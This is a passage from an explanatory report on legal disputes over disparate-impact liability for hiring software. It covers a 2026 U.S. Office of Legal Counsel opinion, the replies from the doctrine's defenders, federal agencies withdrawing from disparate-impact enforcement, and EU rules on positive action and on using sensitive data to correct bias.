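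These limits would make it much harder to challenge hiring software. An employer could refuse a model that was 1 percent less accurate, however much it reduced the disparity. The list of requirements presumed to be job-related includes high school diplomas, although *Griggs* was about Duke Power's diploma requirement. The office explains that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This is a plausible account of the company's motives, but the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding of no discriminatory intent.

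The office's main example of pressure to make racial decisions is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable. The case supports the office's claim that fear of lawsuits can lead to racial decisions, but also shows that the law already restricted such decisions. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares models before scoring anyone is in a better position than New Haven, whose firefighters had already studied for the exam and taken it.

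The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a racially neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. That could cover an employer who picks a model because it selects more Black applicants. The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights ruling about decisions by governments, and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. A dissent is not binding, so the law is less settled than the office suggests.

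The office also complains that employers often have to study their results by group to learn whether the guidelines affect them, which brings race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. But it doesn't say that such studies are illegal, and it accepts statistics, which require group data, as evidence of intentional discrimination.

### Replies from the doctrine's defenders

The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), replies that the law targets unjustified practices, not disparities alone. The center adds that removing a pointless requirement helps people of every race. For example, if an employer stops rejecting applicants with poor credit for jobs that don't involve money, a white applicant who once missed a student loan payment also benefits.

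This is a good answer to the charge that the doctrine demands equal results. It answers the claim about incentives less well, because an employer may prefer balanced numbers to an expensive lawsuit, even one it would win. The guidelines add to that expense. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study showing that a test predicts performance. Simpler rules for justifying a test could reduce the pressure to balance numbers without allowing employers to justify a test with almost any business reason.

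The National Women's Law Center also objects to the office's use of precedent. *Callais* concerned voting, and Congress rejected part of *Wards Cove*, another ruling the office relies on, when it amended Title VII in 1991. The office acknowledges that Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on who has to prove a business justification, but says the requirement to prove causation survived. The two sides nearly agree on causation, since the center also says workers must connect the disparity to a policy. They disagree more about how good an employer's reason has to be.

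### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

The opinion does not bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), so workers can still sue over unintended effects and states can enforce their own laws. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination law out of its analysis because courts scrutinize distinctions by age less strictly than those by race. Its argument therefore doesn't directly undermine the age claims against Workday.

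But private plaintiffs can expect less help from the federal government. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on affirmative action in the summer of 2026, and in October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the Rite Aid case, has also given up claims based on unintended effects (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The 2026 credit rule took the same approach to lending.

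In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating unintended effects as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Private lawsuits cannot replace federal enforcement here, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over such effects under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programs.

State laws that impose liability for disparate effects may also face a challenge. Trump's order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides them or whether they are unconstitutional. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to states, so a court that accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning about race could apply it to these laws too.

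Employers therefore face legal risk whether they leave a disparity alone or use race to reduce it. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), who welcomed the opinion, expects the EEOC to sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid lawsuits over disparities. Such a case could bring the constitutional question before the courts. Economists and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) still advise employers to monitor their results, since they may need the data to defend themselves. Some of the economists had already noticed fewer new clients asking for broad audits. An employer that finds a disparity is probably safest if it can show that it changed a tool because the tool screened out capable people, not to reach particular numbers.

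### Positive action and sensitive data in Europe

European Union law expressly permits positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality lets member states adopt such measures, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them keep or adopt specific advantages for the underrepresented sex at work. Both provisions are addressed to member states, so a private lender would probably need a basis in national law to set different cut-offs for different ethnic groups.

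The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on preferential treatment in cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed an exception when a man's individual circumstances favored him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favor a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex.

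Hiring software could therefore favor a woman in a tie if someone also considered the man's circumstances, but a lower cut-off for women would look much like the Swedish rule. This distinction is less clear when scores are imprecise. If the difference between a score of 71 and a score of 72 isn't reliable, an employer might reasonably treat the two candidates as tied.

EU law is more permissive about using group data to find and correct bias. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. The developer must also restrict access to the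 data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

The exception allows a developer to use the data, but any correction must still comply with discrimination law. A developer could use ethnicity data to discover that a model misjudges minority applicants and then retrain it, but the exception would not permit separate cut-offs for different groups. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. By contrast, one of the Office of Legal Counsel's objections to the American guidelines is that employers need to study their results by group.
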